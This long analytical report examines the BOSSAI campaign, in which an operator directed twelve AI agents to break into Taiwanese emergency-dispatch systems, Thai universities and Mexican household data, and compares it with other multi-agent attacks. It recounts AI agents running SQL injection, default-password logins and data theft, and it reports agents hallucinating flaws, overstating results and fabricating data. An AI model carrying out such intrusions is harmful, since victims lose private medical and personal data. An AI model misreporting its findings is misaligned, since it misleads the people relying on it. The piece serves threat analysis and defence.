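The 489 potential targets in the Thai campaign were connection points or subsystems, according to SpringNews, and they averaged about eleven for each of the 45 institutions. A university, for example, may run separate websites for admissions, the library and each of its faculties.

The table shows how the list narrowed and how long each stage might take a person without agents. The times are only illustrative and assume five minutes to look at a target and half an hour to test one with ordinary tools.

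| Stage | What came out of it | What a person alone would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 489 potential targets at 45 institutions | Search an index of internet-connected machines and work out who owns them |
| Ranking | The same targets in order of likely weakness | Look briefly at each one, about 41 hours in all |
| Testing | Confirmed weaknesses at five universities, 11% of the 45 | Set up tests and read the responses, about 245 hours for the full list |
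| Taking data | Confirmed theft at three universities, 7% of the 45 | Study a few databases closely and decide what to copy |

The first stage needs little help from an agent because the search index has already done most of that stage's work. The last stage involves so few universities that one person could manage it. Ranking and testing would wear a person out, because together they would take about seven 40-hour weeks of repetitive work, most of which would produce nothing useful.

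A good ranking shortens the testing. Testing only the most promising fifth of the list, 98 targets, would take the operator about 49 hours instead of 245. But mistakes in a ranking are hard to spot. If an agent wrongly puts a vulnerable website near the bottom, the site never gets tested, so the error doesn't show up in the results.

Five is therefore a minimum. The other 40 institutions may be secure, or the agents may have tested them badly or not at all. The 11% figure is also not an estimate of how many Thai universities are vulnerable in general, since the operator chose those that looked weakest. Of the five with confirmed weaknesses, three lost data. SpringNews leaves open whether data was also stolen from the other two.

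According to Lagonsin, the stolen data included an administrator table with 2,563 rows from one university and student information from others. The table may list fewer than 2,563 people, because one person can have several entries. SpringNews warns that criminals could use such data to impersonate people, make fraudulent phone calls or get into other systems.

Narrowing the list also made it easier to coordinate the work by hand. If the operator had needed to read a report and paste it into another agent for each of the 489 targets, the handovers alone would have taken days. With a ranked list, the operator only had to do this for the promising targets. A star arrangement, where every handover goes through the operator, can therefore handle a long list of targets as long as most of them are ruled out before a handover is needed.

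### Mexico: collecting in bulk

In Mexico the operator mainly wanted a lot of household data. The larger of two sets held about 206,800 phone records from several cities and affluent neighbourhoods, according to Lagonsin. The other held roughly 124,000 records copied from a directory website. Together they would total about 330,800 records if the sets don't overlap.

The larger set drew partly on government statistics and postal code lists. These normally describe areas, not named residents, so they may have been used to pick out wealthy districts and complete the addresses. The source of the names is unclear. The interest in affluent areas fits a financial motive, because a list of wealthy households is worth more to a fraudster than a random one.

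Thailand's list shrank at every stage, while Mexico's collection only grew. In Mexico, the operator did not have to find a weakness in each household or choose which to pursue. A program that works for one page of a directory will usually work for the next thousand. The agents would have needed to pass few results to one another.

Mistakes also matter less in this kind of work. A nonexistent vulnerability can waste hours of an attacking agent's time, but a wrong phone number wastes only one call, which someone other than the operator may make. The operator could hardly have checked all 206,800 records, since reading them at ten seconds each would take about 574 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The record counts therefore measure how much the operator collected, not how much of it was accurate.

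The numbers were larger in Mexico, but the Mexican case is weaker evidence for what AI agents add. An ordinary program can copy a directory, so an agent would mainly have helped by writing that program faster. In Thailand, an agent could at least have replaced some of the judgement involved in ranking and testing.

### Greater reach, but not greater sophistication?

The evidence is uneven for Acronis's claim that AI can let one person work on more targets without necessarily making their methods more sophisticated.

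The methods were ordinary, and after the case ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response centre, made six recommendations that an organisation could have received ten years ago. According to SpringNews, they include fixing vulnerabilities promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting access to data and watching logs for unusual activity.

But AI may still have made the operator more capable, even though the methods were old, since nobody has established what the operator could do before. Someone who could not carry out an SQL injection alone but can with an agent's help has gained an ability. Setting up twelve agents also takes some skill, and Acronis compares BOSSAI to systems that many professionals try to build for their own work, though the operator had help from commercial models. The claim about sophistication is therefore well supported for the attacks, but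 less so for the attacker.

The agents attacked only a fraction of the "hundreds of organisations in eleven countries" they targeted. Reyes reports that they obtained data or access at about ten organisations and attacked about 15 others without a confirmed break-in. Those 25 or so are at most about one in eight of the targets, assuming "hundreds" means at least 200. The rest were only scanned or queued.

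Whether 25 organisations is a lot for one person to attack depends on how long the attacks took. If they all fell within the researchers' twelve days of observation, the operator attacked about two organisations a day, which would be remarkable for somebody working alone. If they go back to April, when the first attacks on fire services took place according to Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, the rate was less than one a week, which one competent person could probably manage without agents. Dates for the individual attacks would show which rate is right, and would be the most useful evidence Acronis could add to its case that agents gave the operator greater reach.

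UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises a different campaign, investigated by the security research team Unit 42, in which an attacker went after more than 460 targets. The AI broke into none of them by itself, and the attacker compromised all three confirmed victims by hand. Unit 42 judged that the AI failed narrowly, since weaker default settings on the targets would have let it in. BOSSAI did better with a person in the loop, but the two campaigns also differed in their targets and tools, so the person's involvement may not explain the better results.

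Acronis held much the same view of AI before it published the BOSSAI findings. Tarre (2026), in *Acronis says frontier AI is speeding cyber attacks*, reported in July that Santiago Pontiroli, who later co-wrote the BOSSAI post, regarded AI as an accelerator and not a wholly new class of risk. The conclusion may still be right, but the BOSSAI case doesn't independently confirm it, because researchers who expect to find acceleration may be quicker to see it.

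A later Acronis threat report cites the BOSSAI operator and concludes that AI helps some attackers shorten the attack lifecycle, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Acronis says AI is speeding up cyberattacks across cloud*. BOSSAI is a poor example of this because of the waits between one agent and the next. But an attacker can have a wide reach without being fast, for instance by having a hundred targets in progress while each attack takes a month.

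The operator's modest methods should not be too reassuring. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the patterns challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good guide to the risk. The operator took Thai students' information with an old technique, but that does not make the theft less harmful to them.

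### The operator's attention as the limit

Agents can work around the clock. If nine of them each produced one report an hour, they would produce 216 reports a day, and an operator who worked ten hours would have less than three minutes to read each one and decide what to do with it. These numbers are invented, but Acronis found that the agents at times produced more data than one operator could handle.

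Computer engineers describe a similar limit with Amdahl's law. If only a share p of a job can be split among n workers, the job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n). Suppose agents can do 80 hours of a 100-hour job, and the operator has to spend the other 20 reading, choosing and passing things on. Nine agents, each as fast as a person, would cut the 80 hours to about nine, so the job would take about 29 hours and be done about three and a half times as fast. Even a thousand agents could not make it more than five times as fast, because the operator's 20 hours would remain.

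The agents can also increase the operator's share of the work by producing false findings and long reports. If these raised it from 20 hours to 40, the same job with nine agents would take 49 hours, and the gain would fall to about twofold. Adding agents at that point would mostly give the operator more reports to read. A more reliable model would help more, because the operator could trust a short summary and skip the full report.

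The operator could have saved time by linking the agents directly or by having one of them sort the reports. But the sorting agent might have discarded a real weakness, and direct links would have passed on false findings without anyone seeing them. Because the models that BOSSAI used for attacks were unreliable, automatic handovers could easily have made the results worse. Automatic handovers between better models might remove much of the limit on how many targets one person can manage, so BOSSAI is not a good guide to what that number will be in future.

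None of the accounts of BOSSAI measures how many hours the agents saved, or even how long the operator worked. Researchers might be able to make a rough estimate from the server's files. If the conversations and command history are timestamped, they could see how long a finished report waited before the operator pasted it into another agent. Long waits would confirm that the operator was the bottleneck. To calculate the hours saved, researchers would also need to know how long the operator takes to do the same work without agents, which the server probably didn't record.

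## What the attacks achieved and what the agents got wrong

BOSSAI hit either hundreds of organisations or about ten, depending on what counts as a hit. The table sorts the targets by how far the agents got, using figures from The Hacker News and Reyes.

| What happened | Number of organisations |
|---|---|
| The agents collected data or got into a system | About 10, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand |
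| The agents attacked, but nobody has confirmed a break-in | About 15 |
| The agents had only scanned the target, or it was still in a queue | The rest of the "hundreds", including targets in at least eight other countries |

The agents got something from ten of the 25 or so organisations they attacked, or about 40%. The operator favoured targets that seemed weak, and the agents did not have to break into all ten, so this success rate is less impressive than it looks.

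The press accounts identify at least seven organisations that seem to belong in the top row: the Taipei dispatch system, the Taipei patient platform, a dispatch-technology supplier, a lending firm and three Thai universities. The Mexican directory website may be another, although copying public pages is not a break-in. If a break-in means getting past a login or exploiting a flaw, five organisations were broken into: the supplier, the lending firm and the three universities. The dispatch system would be a sixth if its interface had any protection.

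"No confirmed break-in" also doesn't rule out a break-in. The agents may have failed at all 15 organisations in the middle row, or they may have broken into at least one and left the evidence on one of the rented servers.

### The Taiwanese targets

The agents concentrated on Taiwan far more than on any other country, and The Hacker News considers the emergency dispatch data the most serious confirmed harm there. The records came from a system for 119, Taiwan's number for ambulances and fire engines. They cover seven of Taipei's twelve districts and list each incident's time, response type, case status and location down to the street.

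A street and a time can be enough to identify someone, even though none of those fields is a name. A neighbour who saw the ambulance, or anyone with a list of residents, could work out whose case it was.

The records describe cases and do not track ambulances live, so an intruder could not have used them to follow a vehicle through the city. But a fresh case record can still be useful. 張 reports the Investigation Bureau's finding that undertakers who bought dispatch information could reach the scene immediately after a death. To do that, they needed the address of the emergency rather than the ambulance's location.

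The patient platform held more intimate data: recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), ambulance video and, according to Lagonsin, patients' vital signs. The data dated from 2018 but is still sensitive, because a heart condition may last for life and a video of someone in an ambulance is no less embarrassing eight years later.

The agents got into the dispatch-technology supplier's database with a default login for the "root" account, which normally has full control of a database and can change or delete records as well as read them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents changed or deleted any. A supplier can also be a route to its customers, in this case fire services, but no source reports that the agents got beyond the supplier's own database. They had access to at least 18 tables. That number is hard to interpret, because one table might hold a list of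 vehicle types and another every user's password.

The lending firm lost information from an account table. Lagonsin reported 16 injection points there, but they count as one successful attack. Websites often reuse the same faulty code on many pages, and an attacker needs only one injection point to reach the database.

### Was the medical data stolen?

Acronis's post and Lagonsin's article are both inconsistent about whether patient data was stolen. The post's summary describes medical data as stolen, but its detailed account describes patient records only as exposed. The article includes patient care records in the "confirmed data theft", but later says that the patient platform "exposed" its data while the agents "extracted" records from the dispatch system.

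Acronis may have counted the dispatch records as medical data because they concern ambulance calls. The agents certainly took those records, so in that case the summary would be correct even if nobody had copied any ECGs. Alternatively, the summary may be careless, since it compresses several incidents into one sentence.

The technical difference between exposure and theft is smaller than it sounds, because a website sends a copy of a record to the computer of anyone who opens it. An agent or the operator probably opened at least a few records, since Acronis would otherwise have had difficulty finding out what they contained. Whether anyone saved the records in bulk matters more, because a saved collection can be searched, sold and copied again after the website is fixed.

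Acronis's detailed account doesn't mention a large set of patient records on the attacker's server, and Acronis would have had good reason to report one if it had found it. This makes bulk theft less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the copies could have been on another machine. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the records were exposed and possibly copied.

People other than the operator may have visited the platform. While it was open, anyone who found it could have read the records, with or without AI.

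### Familiar weaknesses

The weaknesses that Reyes lists behind the successes all have well-known remedies.

| Weakness | Where it worked | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Default password | Dispatch-technology supplier | Change the password before connecting the system to the internet |
| Interface or website open to outsiders | Taipei dispatch system and patient platform | Require a login and check what each user is allowed to see |
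| SQL injection | Lending firm and three Thai universities | Write the website so that the database treats visitors' input only as data |

Security specialists have warned about SQL injection since the late 1990s, and about default passwords for longer. These weaknesses survive because organisations run old systems, lose track of what they have connected to the internet, or rely on suppliers that no longer support their products. An attacker who keeps searching will find some of these weaknesses in any large group of organisations, and AI agents can keep searching for a long time.

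The agents did well where a single weakness gave them direct access to the data, but badly where they needed another step, such as installing the web shell at the dispatch supplier. The encryption key from the emergency management website let them read the contents of session cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a logged-in user. But there is no confirmed sign that they logged in as the administrator identified in the cookies.

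These are only two cases, and better-defended systems are harder for anyone to attack. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about Acronis's statement that the investigation demonstrates "the effectiveness with which a single operator can act". The operator was effective against organisations that had left something open. There is very little evidence that BOSSAI could defeat a reasonably well-maintained system.

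### Flaws that did not exist

The nonexistent flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre was supposedly in Apache, a widely used program for running websites. It would have let an outsider run programs on the centre's server (remote code execution), which is among the findings that interest attackers most.

No published account explains the mistake, but the way scanners work can produce this kind of error. Many read a program's version number and look up the flaws known for that version. If an administrator has installed a patch that leaves the version number unchanged, the scanner will report a flaw that is no longer there. Others send a test request and look for a reply that suggests a flaw, but a server without the flaw may give the same reply.

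According to Lagonsin, some agents hallucinated vulnerabilities and some misread failed tests as discoveries. An invented vulnerability is often fairly easy to expose because the agent has no test result to support it. Misread tests are harder to catch because the agent has a real result but has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a website refuses a request with a page that reads "access denied" but also sends a status code that means the page loaded correctly, an agent that checks only the code will record a success.

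More capable models also have trouble telling real flaws from apparent ones. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark from Amazon's cloud business that mixes real vulnerabilities with safe code that looks risky. Models tested on it produced many false positives.

### Why more than half of the findings could be false

Most of the penetration testing tool's high and critical findings were false, which can happen even with a fairly accurate tool if most of the systems it tests are secure.

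Suppose a tool detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 3% of the systems that don't have one. The table shows what happens when it tests 1,000 systems. The numbers are invented.

| Systems that have the flaw | Correct findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 29 | 62% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 30 | 77% |

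The tool is equally accurate in every row. The list gets worse because there are fewer real flaws to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. An operator who adds hundreds of unvetted targets to attack as many organisations as possible will usually bring in many secure systems, and must then search a longer list with a smaller proportion of real weaknesses. Choosing likely targets beforehand, as the operator did in Thailand, produces a shorter list with a larger proportion of real weaknesses.

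Lagonsin does not give the number of findings behind the figure for BOSSAI's tool or explain how Acronis decided which were false. The figure covers only one tool and the two highest ratings, so it is not an error rate for the whole system.

### Checking 100 findings

If the tool reports 100 findings rated high or critical, 60 of them false, and each takes half an hour to check, the operator will spend 50 hours checking them all. Thirty of those hours will be spent on flaws that do not exist. The other 40 findings are real weaknesses, but some will be of no use in an attack.

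How much this hurts the operator depends on whether the findings concern one organisation or many. If all 100 concern one organisation, the operator can stop at the first real one. In random order, reaching it takes an average of (100 + 1) / (40 + 1), or about two and a half, checks, which take an hour and a quarter. If the findings concern 100 different organisations, the operator has to check every one to learn which 40 organisations are vulnerable.

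A defender has to deal with all 40 real weaknesses on the list, because a single remaining one may be enough for a break-in. An attacker with the same list can ignore 39 of them, so a tool that would frustrate a security department may still be good enough for a criminal.

The operator could also have asked another agent to check the list. Suppose that agent threw out 48 of the 60 false findings, but also four of the 40 real ones. That would leave 48 findings, 36 of them real, and the operator would need 24 hours instead of 50. Most attackers would probably accept losing four weaknesses to save 26 hours.

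Defenders already use agents in a similar way. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded*, reports that an AI agent changed the rating of 75% of 9,967 high-severity findings about cloud systems. The lower ratings suggest that the original ones were a poor guide to urgency, though they do not mean that the findings were false. About half of the agent's verdicts relied on evidence from outside the item the scanner had flagged.

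That evidence would have been harder to get in BOSSAI, because an agent checking a pasted report would have had to test the target again. The defenders' agent could examine the environment around a finding.

### More output than one person could read

Acronis describes agents "bombarding the operator with information", and it regards the failure rate of AI agents as badly underreported.

A large number of reports and the mistakes in them make each other worse. A person with three reports to read can question a doubtful claim. With 200, the same person will skim and tend to look for words such as "critical" and "confirmed", which also appear in false findings. They may miss a modest but accurate note about a default password, even though it would be more useful than a dramatic report about a flaw that does not exist.

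Findings also go out of date. If the operator takes three weeks to get to a report, the organisation may have repaired the weakness, changed the password or taken the system offline. The operator will then waste time on a report that was correct when the agent wrote it.

The targets waiting in at least eight countries may be a sign of this overload. Agents can scan much faster than one person can read results and arrange attacks, so one would expect a backlog. However, the researchers saw the operation at a particular moment, and a campaign that had just begun in those countries would look much the same. Knowing how long each target had been in the queue would help to distinguish the two.

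It is also hard to say how often the agents failed overall. Acronis says it recorded many examples of failures, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks attempted. An agent that made 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks would be useful, while one that made 50 in 60 tasks would be almost worthless. The ten or so successes show that the agents were of some use to the operator, but they are consistent with a wide range of error rates.

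### The Honduran military target

False positives waste time on useless targets. The agent that came across the Honduran military during a search concerning Mexico made the opposite error, at least from the operator's point of view, by dropping a target that might have been valuable.

Acronis's summary calls the target a "military base", while Lagonsin calls it a "host", meaning a computer or other device on a network. The agent can only have found a host, whoever owned it. Neither account mentions a weakness in the machine or anything valuable on it, so Acronis's description of it as potentially lucrative is a guess based on its owner.

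The operator's platforms were made for authorised tests, where testers have to obey a contract and attacking a system outside the agreed set may be illegal. Their design may have encouraged the agent to read its task literally and treat the limits as strict. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

The agent reportedly dropped the machine from the list because it was out of scope, and nothing suggests that the agent was showing restraint toward a military target. If the machine had been in Mexico, the agent would presumably have kept it on the list.

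Agents left to interpret their instructions may drift beyond their scope or, as here, read the instructions too narrowly. A narrow reading is harder to notice because the final report may look normal even when an agent has dropped a target, whereas attacking too widely at least produces unexpected results.

The agent could have continued its Mexican search without interrupting the operator or dropping the target, by listing the Honduran machine at the end of its report as found but not pursued. The operator would have needed a few seconds to read this, but would have missed it if they didn't read to the end.

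Some record of the decision must have existed, because Acronis learned of it. The operator could probably have found the same passage, but only by reading through the agents' conversations, work the agents were supposed to make unnecessary. The summary mentions the Honduran target as one example among several, so there may be other passages like it that the operator never read.

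## What Taiwan's criminal investigation adds

Acronis started from the attacker's server and worked towards the victims, while investigators in Taiwan started by asking how an undertaker was learning of emergencies so quickly. On 16 November 2026, the Investigation Bureau announced that three suspects had used rented servers overseas to run an automated attack system called BOSSAI. According to 張, the Bureau alleges that they had attacked fire and ambulance dispatch systems since April and sold notices of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses. No court has tried these allegations.

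### From an undertaker to three alleged hackers

The case began on 2 September, when police in Zhongli, a district of Taoyuan, near Taipei, caught an undertaker who had no registered business. 詹 reports that officers had come to deal with a heated argument between the undertaker and a bereaved family. They searched the undertaker and found a vaping cartridge containing etomidate, an anaesthetic that Taiwan controls as an illegal drug.

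The drug turned out to matter less than what investigators learned about the undertaker. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) gives the local police's account, in which the undertaker told families that a public agency had sent help with the funeral, then charged high fees for services that never came. Families are more likely to believe this story from someone who arrives before they have told anyone about the death. A Taoyuan prosecutor therefore had the police and the Investigation Bureau form a joint team to find out where the undertaker's information came from.

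The team looked for abnormal connections in system records, compared them with other digital traces, and concluded that the undertaker had worked with three people who had a background in information technology. Police allege that the group broke into systems at the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department and obtained the time, place and type of emergency calls. They also allege that a second-hand dealer sold the undertaker radios programmed with the fire service's channels, and that the undertaker used them to listen to ambulance dispatches.

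The investigation took more than two months, so it was well under way when Acronis published its post on 4 November. The case against the suspects is therefore at least partly independent of the company's findings, but it is unclear from the reports when investigators first learned that the attackers were using AI agents. The first search came six days after the post. Police may have moved sooner because of the post, since suspects who read about their own server have a good reason to wipe their devices, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

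### Differences over dates and numbers

The Bureau says the searches took place on 12 and 13 November. According to 張's report, eight teams went to the Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan homes of the three suspects and people connected with them, and seized computers and phones. The local police give the dates as 10 and 12 November and report four arrests and two witnesses.

The police and the Bureau may be describing different parts of the same operation. The fourth person in the police count is the radio dealer, whom the Bureau does not include among the hackers. If police went to the dealer on 10 November and the Bureau counted only the later searches for the hackers, that would explain most of the difference, but no report confirms this.

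The reports also differ on how many people are in custody. 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026) lists two hackers, while 詹 counts three people, including the undertaker. The table combines the reports.

| Person | Among the Bureau's three? | Among the police's four? | Custody decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertaker | No | No, already caught in September | Detained |
| Two of the alleged hackers | Yes | Yes | Detained |
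| Third alleged hacker | Yes | Yes | Released on bail of NT$137,000, a few thousand US dollars |
| Radio dealer | No | Yes | Court refused to order detention |

A prosecutor told 詹 that the court had approved detention for three people, and also mentioned four defendants. The statement fits the table if prosecutors asked the court to detain the undertaker, the dealer and two of the hackers.

The detained suspects may not receive visitors. Courts generally impose this condition to stop suspects from coordinating their stories or having evidence destroyed, so it is weak evidence of who did what. The third suspect's release on bail also doesn't prove that this person played a smaller part.

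The suspected offences are computer misuse and breaches of Taiwan's telecommunications and data protection laws. None of the reports from 16 and 17 November mentions an indictment, and Radar Digital notes that the custody decisions are precautionary, not convictions. Prosecutors were still widening the investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026). Taiwanese law allows two months of detention before an indictment, with one two-month extension, so prosecutors have until about mid-March 2027 to indict the two detained hackers or release them.

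### The alleged trade in cardiac arrests

The notices concerned people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. Most such patients die, so an undertaker who sees a notice learns where a family will probably soon need a funeral. The information loses its value within hours, once the family has chosen another undertaker.

A buyer would therefore need a steady supply of new notices, and a single theft of old records would be nearly useless. If the Bureau is right, the hackers either kept their access for months or could easily get in again. BOSSAI's agents were poor at establishing lasting access to a victim's network, but they may not have needed it. Once someone has found an interface that accepts requests from outsiders, like the one on the Taipei dispatch system, an ordinary script can check it every minute for new cardiac arrests. The agents may then have contributed mainly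 by finding a way in, with little left to do afterwards.

The undertaker's role is unclear. The Bureau describes hackers who sold information to funeral businesses in general, whereas 詹 reports that the undertaker had plotted with the hackers since April to win business. The undertaker could have been a customer, a partner, or somebody who passed the notices on to other firms. The reports do not include prices, the number of businesses that bought notices, or the number of families those businesses approached.

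Taiwan's public broadcaster reported in September 2025 that hackers working with funeral businesses had broken into Kaohsiung's 119 emergency call system. No published account connects that case with BOSSAI, but it shows that funeral businesses sought hackers' help before the attacks of April 2026.

The radios make it harder to work out how much harm the AI agents did. An undertaker who can listen to dispatches can learn where an ambulance is going without a hacker. Written records have some advantages, since software can pick out the cardiac arrests and nobody has to sit by a radio all night. But the police have not said whether the undertaker found any particular family through the stolen records or over the radio, so the undertaker might have visited some of the families even without BOSSAI.

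### Which systems did the attackers enter?

The authorities and Acronis agree on the name BOSSAI, the use of several AI agents and the attackers' interest in emergency services. They do not clearly agree on any system that the attackers entered. The table compares the authorities' allegations with Acronis's findings as The Hacker News reports them.

| System | Acronis's findings | The authorities' allegations |
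|---|---|---|
| National Fire Agency | Agents guessed passwords at its login portal, without confirmed access | Hackers broke in and took dispatch data |
| Taoyuan fire department | Not named, but could be one of five cities whose systems the agents scanned | Hackers broke in and took dispatch data |
| Taipei dispatch system | Agents took records | Not named |
| Dispatch-technology supplier | Agents got into its database | Not named |

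The Bureau refers to attacks on "central and local" fire agencies, which could include Taipei's. Both accounts also describe stolen information about the times, places and types of emergency calls. Any dispatch system holds these details, so the similarity does not show that the records came from the same place.

Timing could explain much of the mismatch, because few traces of a break-in in May might have remained on the server when the researchers examined it in the autumn.

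The two sides also had different evidence and may use different standards. The police had records from the victims, which could show a successful login that the attacker's server did not. But in an announcement, police can call an attack a break-in before anyone has had to prove it in court.

Taoyuan's fire department changed the security of the connections between its systems and others after receiving a warning, according to 張. This is slight evidence that dispatch data may have leaked through such a connection, which could have happened even if every attempt to guess a password at the National Fire Agency had failed. But the department has not explained what, if anything, was wrong, and it may only have been taking precautions.

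Its other measures include watching for unusual logins, installing software that detects suspicious behaviour on individual computers, and ordering regular penetration tests. It will also block malicious internet addresses, which is probably the least useful step because attackers can rent a new server in minutes. 詹 adds that the department will regularly change its encryption settings to protect its communications.

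The Bureau says that the hackers used AI agents to break into the fire services, but it has not published evidence that an agent obtained the notices that were allegedly sold. One of the suspects could have got into the National Fire Agency another way, such as with a stolen password, while BOSSAI's agents were still failing to get past the login page. The strongest allegation of a sale comes from Taoyuan, whereas the strongest public evidence that agents took dispatch data comes from Taipei.

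### Money as a motive

Acronis could not identify a clear goal but thought the operator probably wanted to make money. The Bureau's account supports this guess and adds an alleged buyer. The phones and notebooks police seized may contain messages about prices and payments.

A paying customer in Taiwan would also help explain why the agents attacked Taiwanese emergency services so heavily. It would not explain the rest of the campaign, because an undertaker in Taoyuan has no obvious use for Thai students' details or Mexican households' phone numbers. The operator may have had other buyers for that data, or may have collected it hoping to find one later.

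Police caught the undertaker in early September, and Acronis says it identified the campaign in the "recent weeks" before 4 November. If the agents took the Taipei records during those weeks, somebody was still collecting dispatch data after the alleged customer had been arrested. That would suggest other customers, which is consistent with the Bureau's reference to funeral businesses in the plural. If the agents took the records in the summer, the timing doesn't suggest other customers.

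### One operator or several people?

The conflict over how many people were involved is the hardest to settle. Acronis describes a single attacker in Hualien City, while the Bureau alleges there were three hackers. The police account adds an undertaker and a radio dealer.

Both accounts could be right. One person may have run the agents while the others supplied passwords, rented servers, found buyers or handled the money. Police would still treat all of them as suspects, since a person can take part in a computer crime without typing a command. The Bureau searched Hualien as well as Kaohsiung and Taoyuan, on the other side of the island, which is compatible with this explanation. But no investigator has described such a division of roles, and the reports do not say which suspect lives where.

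Acronis may instead have mistaken several people for one, because colleagues who share an account can look like a single user in its command history. Alternatively, one or more of the three people the police suspect may have had little to do with BOSSAI.

The seized devices might show whether BOSSAI had one operator or several. If only one suspect's computer had logged into the BOSSAI server, Acronis's conclusion would look much stronger. Logins from two or three suspects' machines would point to a group, especially if they overlapped in time.

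The number of people who ran the agents affects how much BOSSAI shows about what a lone attacker can do. If three people ran them, the number of targets is less impressive, and the operator's struggle to read all the output would need another explanation. Even if one person ran them, the alleged business still depended on other people. The agents could scan a fire department's systems, but nothing suggests that they also found undertakers to buy the results.

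The Taiwanese allegations concern Taiwan's fire services, not the operations abroad. Radar Digital notes that neither Acronis's findings nor the official statement establishes that the three suspects took part in all the international activity. Nothing published ties each of them to the Thai universities, the Mexican phone records or the targets in other countries. A conviction over the dispatch data would therefore not, by itself, establish who was responsible for the attacks abroad.

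## How other multi-agent attacks divided the work

Acronis uses the word "novelly" to introduce the twelve-agent arrangement, in a sentence that covers the number of agents, their separate roles, how they worked together and their use of open-source penetration testing platforms. It is unclear which of these Acronis considers new. Acronis is very unlikely to mean the use of multiple agents in an attack, because the same post links to an Anthropic report that describes several such attacks.

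Multi-agent attacks differ mainly in who assigns the tasks, how results pass between agents, who checks the findings and what a person still has to do. BOSSAI's operator assigned the agents their tasks, passed results between them and had to do most of the checking.

### The July attack on Taiwanese government systems

BOSSAI is easy to confuse with a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, because in both cases AI agents attacked Taiwanese public bodies and a company found the attacker's own files. Dream, an Israeli AI company, discovered the July attack and published its research on 12 August, nearly three months before Acronis's post. According to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs found clear signs that the attack came from overseas. Experts suspect hackers from China, though neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. Acronis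 places BOSSAI's operator in Taiwan.

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack that began at a single government portal and reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system, whereas BOSSAI's main targets in Taiwan were emergency services.

The July system was built on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent platforms. As SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* explains, it attacked in 12 waves over about four days, with up to eight sub-agents running at once. A sub-agent gets its task from other software, often another agent, instead of from a person. Each sub-agent had its own target or technique. Together they mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

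The accounts disagree on how many sub-agents there were. CPO Magazine describes eight lettered subsystems, while the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports 17, labeled A to Q, with at most eight in use at once. CPO Magazine may have mistaken that maximum for the total. A letter probably identified an assignment more than a permanent job, since each sub-agent in July seems to have existed to try one technique or attack one target, whereas BOSSAI's agents kept the same jobs.

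Each wave could build on the one before. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the agents evaluated their attacks and improved the next ones. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck describes sub-agents that ranked possible routes into the systems, switched techniques when one failed and looked for alternatives online. In BOSSAI, agents could pass such lessons to each other only through the operator.

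Press coverage is vaguer about how the July system checked its findings. OODA Loop reports that the agents evaluated vulnerabilities as well as finding them. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT describes one agent checking whether another had found anything, but this may be the newsletter's own illustration, since it appears in a comparison of the agents to a human team. Attacking in waves also provides a crude check, because an invalid stolen password will fail when the next wave tries it.

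Sources disagree more about the human role. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry called it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with AI agents. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that many security professionals also did not go as far as calling it fully autonomous, and according to CPO Magazine a person deployed and managed the agents. Twelve waves in four days is one every eight hours on average, so a person would have had time to read the results and change the plan between waves, even if nobody intervened during one.

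### An espionage campaign from 2025

Attackers had automated much of this coordination before BOSSAI's first alleged attacks on fire services in April 2026. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

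The group's framework used Claude to split an intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave these to Claude sub-agents. The surrounding software tracked each attack's progress, collected results from different sessions and moved the attack to its next stage. In BOSSAI, the operator did this work. The two systems otherwise had similar tooling, since both connected standard penetration testing tools to their agents through MCP servers.

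People chose the targets and approved a few important steps: the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could oversee six intrusions at once.

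A person who approves steps in an attack can still delay it, but only at those steps, whereas BOSSAI's operator could delay it at every handover.

Claude also kept structured notes on the services, passwords and data it had found. The notes let the group resume a campaign after a break or hand it to someone else. Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams.

False findings persisted even with better coordination. Claude tested whether a weakness was exploitable before a person approved the attack, but it often overstated its results and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. False findings like BOSSAI's can therefore occur without abliterated models or results passed by hand, although commercial models have improved a great deal since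 2025.

### Shared memory and second checks in 2026

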